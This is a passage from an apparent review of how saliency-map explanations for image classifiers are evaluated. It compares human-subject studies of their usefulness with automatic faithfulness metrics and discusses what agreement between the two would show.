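The table shows how often people were right. One set of pictures came from ImageNet, and the other showed dogs of 120 breeds. Both sets included some pictures that the researchers had altered to fool the network.

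| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation is the most relevant method here because it searches for the pixels that maximise the class probability, which is very close to searching for a high SCG. On ImageNet, its users did not do significantly better than users of the other maps. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse than people with no map. This may be because the method finds the best available evidence for whatever label the network gave. When that label is wrong, someone who can't tell the breeds apart has little basis for rejecting that evidence.

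The eye-catching object maps serve as a control. People who used them did about as well on both sets as people who used Grad-CAM, so this task provides no evidence that people learned anything about the particular classifier from Grad-CAM.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that people's accuracy correlated poorly with three scores based on annotated boxes: the pointing game and two measures of how much the map overlaps the box. A map can highlight the object without helping anyone decide whether the label is right. The researchers didn't test insertion, deletion or any other score that runs the classifier on altered pictures, so the poor correlation concerns box-based scores and shouldn't be cited against SCG.

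### Whether a map helps people predict the classifier

Nguyen and colleagues' participants could often rely on their own knowledge of what was in the picture. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) removed much of that advantage by asking people to predict the classifier's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They recruited 1,150 people and kept about 240 for each of three tasks. Three times, each participant studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and heat maps, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without heat maps. If the maps had been shown during the test, they could have revealed the answers without explaining anything.

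One control group saw no heat maps. A method's utility is the accuracy of people who trained with its maps divided by the accuracy of this control group, so a utility of 1 means the maps made no difference. Another control group saw maps made without the classifier, which highlighted whatever was visually prominent.

The tasks were:

- **Husky or wolf.** The network had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass.
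- **Leaves.** The network separated two plant families that most people can't tell apart.
- **Foxes.** The network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of its answers in the test were wrong.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
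| Gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Prominent areas (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped people predict the network's answers on the husky images. By the last round, its users were right 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. None of the methods helped with the fox images.

The 2018 ranking placed gradients above occlusion, an order that Zhang and colleagues couldn't support. In the table, of the two methods, only occlusion was significantly better than no map for the huskies, and only gradients were for the leaves. Which method is more useful depends on the task, so there is no single correct order for SCG to reproduce.

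Colin and colleagues then found a weak, possibly negative correlation between usefulness and faithfulness, with some of the least useful methods scoring among the best on faithfulness. They write that none of the faithfulness metrics predicts usefulness, but they report only deletion, which is closer to a test of necessity than to SCG's test of sufficiency. Since no map helped with the foxes, the evidence comes from only six methods on two tasks.

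The researchers explain the fox result by saying that a heat map shows which part of an image the classifier uses, but not which feature of that part matters. If a network separates two foxes by the shape of their ears, a good map marks the ears on both, and the viewer still doesn't know whether pointed or rounded ears mean "kit fox". In support of this, the researchers found that maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike, and the fox maps had high similarity for every method. With only three tasks, this pattern is no more than plausible, but it would explain how a person could learn nothing from a region with an SCG of 1.

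*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) compared automatic metrics with experiments on people, using methods from the study of perception. The automatic metrics didn't rank the explanation methods consistently and didn't reflect how useful the explanations were to people. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) reports the same result. The inconsistency partly explains the lack of agreement with people, since metrics that produce different rankings can't all match the same human result.

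### One study with ratings, predictions and seven metrics

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) used most of these measures in one experiment in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* They analysed data from 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology. Each person saw maps from only one method, which was Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that passes only positive gradients back through the network, and it mostly highlights edges.

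The study had 12 rounds, one for each of 12 ImageNet classes. In each round, a participant saw three pictures of the class with their heat maps and estimated what percentage of that class's images a ResNet-50 classifies correctly. The participant then looked at six more pictures and predicted which ones the network would classify correctly. At the end, participants answered questions about trust and satisfaction.

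Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the three groups, but performance did. Grad-CAM users misjudged the network's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME, and both differences from Grad-CAM were significant. On the six extra pictures, the error rates were 37%, 39% and 40% respectively, where guessing would give 50%, and only the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was significant. Users' ratings alone would not have shown that Grad-CAM helped them slightly more.

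Grad-CAM's advantage may not come from what its maps highlight. Its maps were laid over a clearly visible copy of the picture, while LIME's were laid over a faint copy and those from guided backpropagation had no picture underneath. Everyone also saw the original picture above the map, but Grad-CAM users could match the two more easily.

Kares and colleagues calculated seven metrics for the same maps. Insertion and deletion work as before. Monotonicity is the correlation between the map's values and the class probability as pixels are added back. Sparseness and entropy are meant to measure how concise a map is. Average sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the picture changes slightly. The energy pointing game measures the share of the map's total value that falls inside the annotated boxes. The second column shows whether Kares and colleagues treat higher or lower values as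 better.

| Metric | Better | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Higher | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Sparseness | Lower | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Entropy | Lower | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Energy pointing game | Higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

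Guided backpropagation ranks first on four of the seven metrics, although Grad-CAM helped people most. Insertion, the metric closest to SCG, does rank Grad-CAM first. This is only slightly encouraging for SCG, since a random choice among the three methods would be right a third of the time.

The researchers also tested whether, within each group, people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps scored better on the metrics. The next table shows how many percentage points the estimation error grows when the metric rises by 1. Asterisks mark significant results.

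| Metric | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | −6.85 | 0.54 | 9.54* |
| Deletion | 2.36 | 43.43* | 24.32* |
| Monotonicity | −5.53 | 32.37* | −0.86 |
| Sparseness | 13.97 | −46.33* | −13.33* |
| Entropy | −15.26* | 9.03* | −1.38 |
| Average sensitivity | −305.60* | −1.63 | −95.04* |
| Energy pointing game | −13.80* | −17.78* | −5.38 |

The only significant result for insertion was the opposite of what should happen. LIME users made worse estimates for classes with higher insertion scores, though the effect was small, at about one percentage point for a rise of 0.1. Deletion scores were related to estimates in the expected direction in two groups. For guided backpropagation, estimates were about 4.3 points closer to the truth when the deletion score was 0.1 lower. Colin and colleagues compared different methods with one another, while this analysis compares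 classes within one method. The findings don't contradict each other, because a metric can fail at one of these comparisons and work reasonably well for the other.

Kares and colleagues almost certainly read their Sparseness scores in the wrong direction, so their results for conciseness need correcting. They treat a low score as concise, which makes guided backpropagation the least concise of the three methods and Grad-CAM the most. Entropy ranks the methods in the opposite order, and it is easier to believe here because guided backpropagation's thin edges take up less of a picture than Grad-CAM's broad patches. A measure called Sparseness would also normally rise as a map gets sparser, as the Gini index does in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*.

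Reversing the direction of the Sparseness score also reverses one of the study's surprising results. A Sparseness 0.1 higher went with an error about 4.6 points smaller for guided backpropagation and about 1.3 points smaller for LIME. Kares and colleagues took this to mean that less concise maps helped people more. If a higher value means a more concise map, then more concise maps helped, as the researchers had originally expected. Seven of the twelve significant results are then in the expected direction, rather than five, and guided backpropagation gains a fifth win in the table of metrics. Kares and colleagues suggest that developers might have to choose between concise maps and maps that people understand, but after the correction the only significant result supporting this is for entropy in the Grad-CAM group.

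The evidence for all of these links is weaker than the asterisks suggest. Each group made roughly 660 estimates, but everyone in a group saw the same maps, so each metric takes only 12 different values, one per class. The statistical model allows for some people being better estimators than others, but not for some classes being easier to estimate. Suppose the network gets nearly every picture of one class right and most people guess a high figure. If that class's maps also happen to have low deletion scores, the deletion score will seem to predict good estimates even if nobody learned anything from the maps. An experiment with a hundred classes and fewer rounds per person would be more informative than one with more people and the same 12 classes.

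### What agreement would prove

Suppose SCG prefers one saliency method and people prefer another. Researchers disagree about whether that counts against SCG.

On one view, the scores need not agree with human judgement, because the classifier may use cues that no person would choose, and scores that always matched human judgement could not reveal this. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) criticises treating human explanations as the correct answer. It gives the example of a phrase from a Yelp review, "used to be my favorite", which different methods highlight differently. Preferring the map that matches a person's reading assumes that the model relies on the same words. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) makes the same objection to a study that checked the explanations of a cancer-prediction model against scientific knowledge, since a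 model can predict well from other signals. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls the mistake confirmation bias, though it still considers human inspection useful for debugging.

The opposing view is that an explanation should be judged by whether it serves its purpose. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a classifier's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation but would help nobody. If a map is meant to help people understand the classifier and doesn't, it has failed as an explanation even if it scores well.

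Defenders of the prediction task also have a good answer to the argument about strange cues, which is that people don't have to agree with the classifier or find its reasons sensible to predict its output. The husky network relied on snow and grass, which few people would have outlined as evidence of an animal, yet people still learned to predict its output from Grad-CAM's maps. Strange cues are therefore a good excuse for low ratings and for missing the annotated object, but a much weaker one for maps that don't help people predict the classifier's output.

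The other side replies that a prediction task tests both the map and whether a person can see the cue and put it into words. If a network tells two foxes apart by a slight difference in the ears, a map that marks the ears is correct, and no other correct map would be more useful. The scattered pixels in Carter and colleagues' study of overinterpretation are an extreme case. A false explanation can also be useful, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system that highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong.

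This reply supports SCG as a measure of what the classifier needs. It doesn't show that a high SCG makes a good explanation, because in the fox case a heat map could score high even though it is the wrong tool.

Disagreement with people is strong evidence against a score only when the classifier relies on a cue that people can recognise. A faithful map ought to be useful in that case, so a score that ranks less useful maps higher is suspect. The husky task comes close to meeting this condition, and Colin and colleagues have released their data and software. Anyone could calculate SCG for the same six methods and see whether Grad-CAM comes first and gradient × input near the bottom. This would compare the 2018 score with human performance directly, but six methods on one network is a small test, so it would need repeating on several networks with different planted cues.
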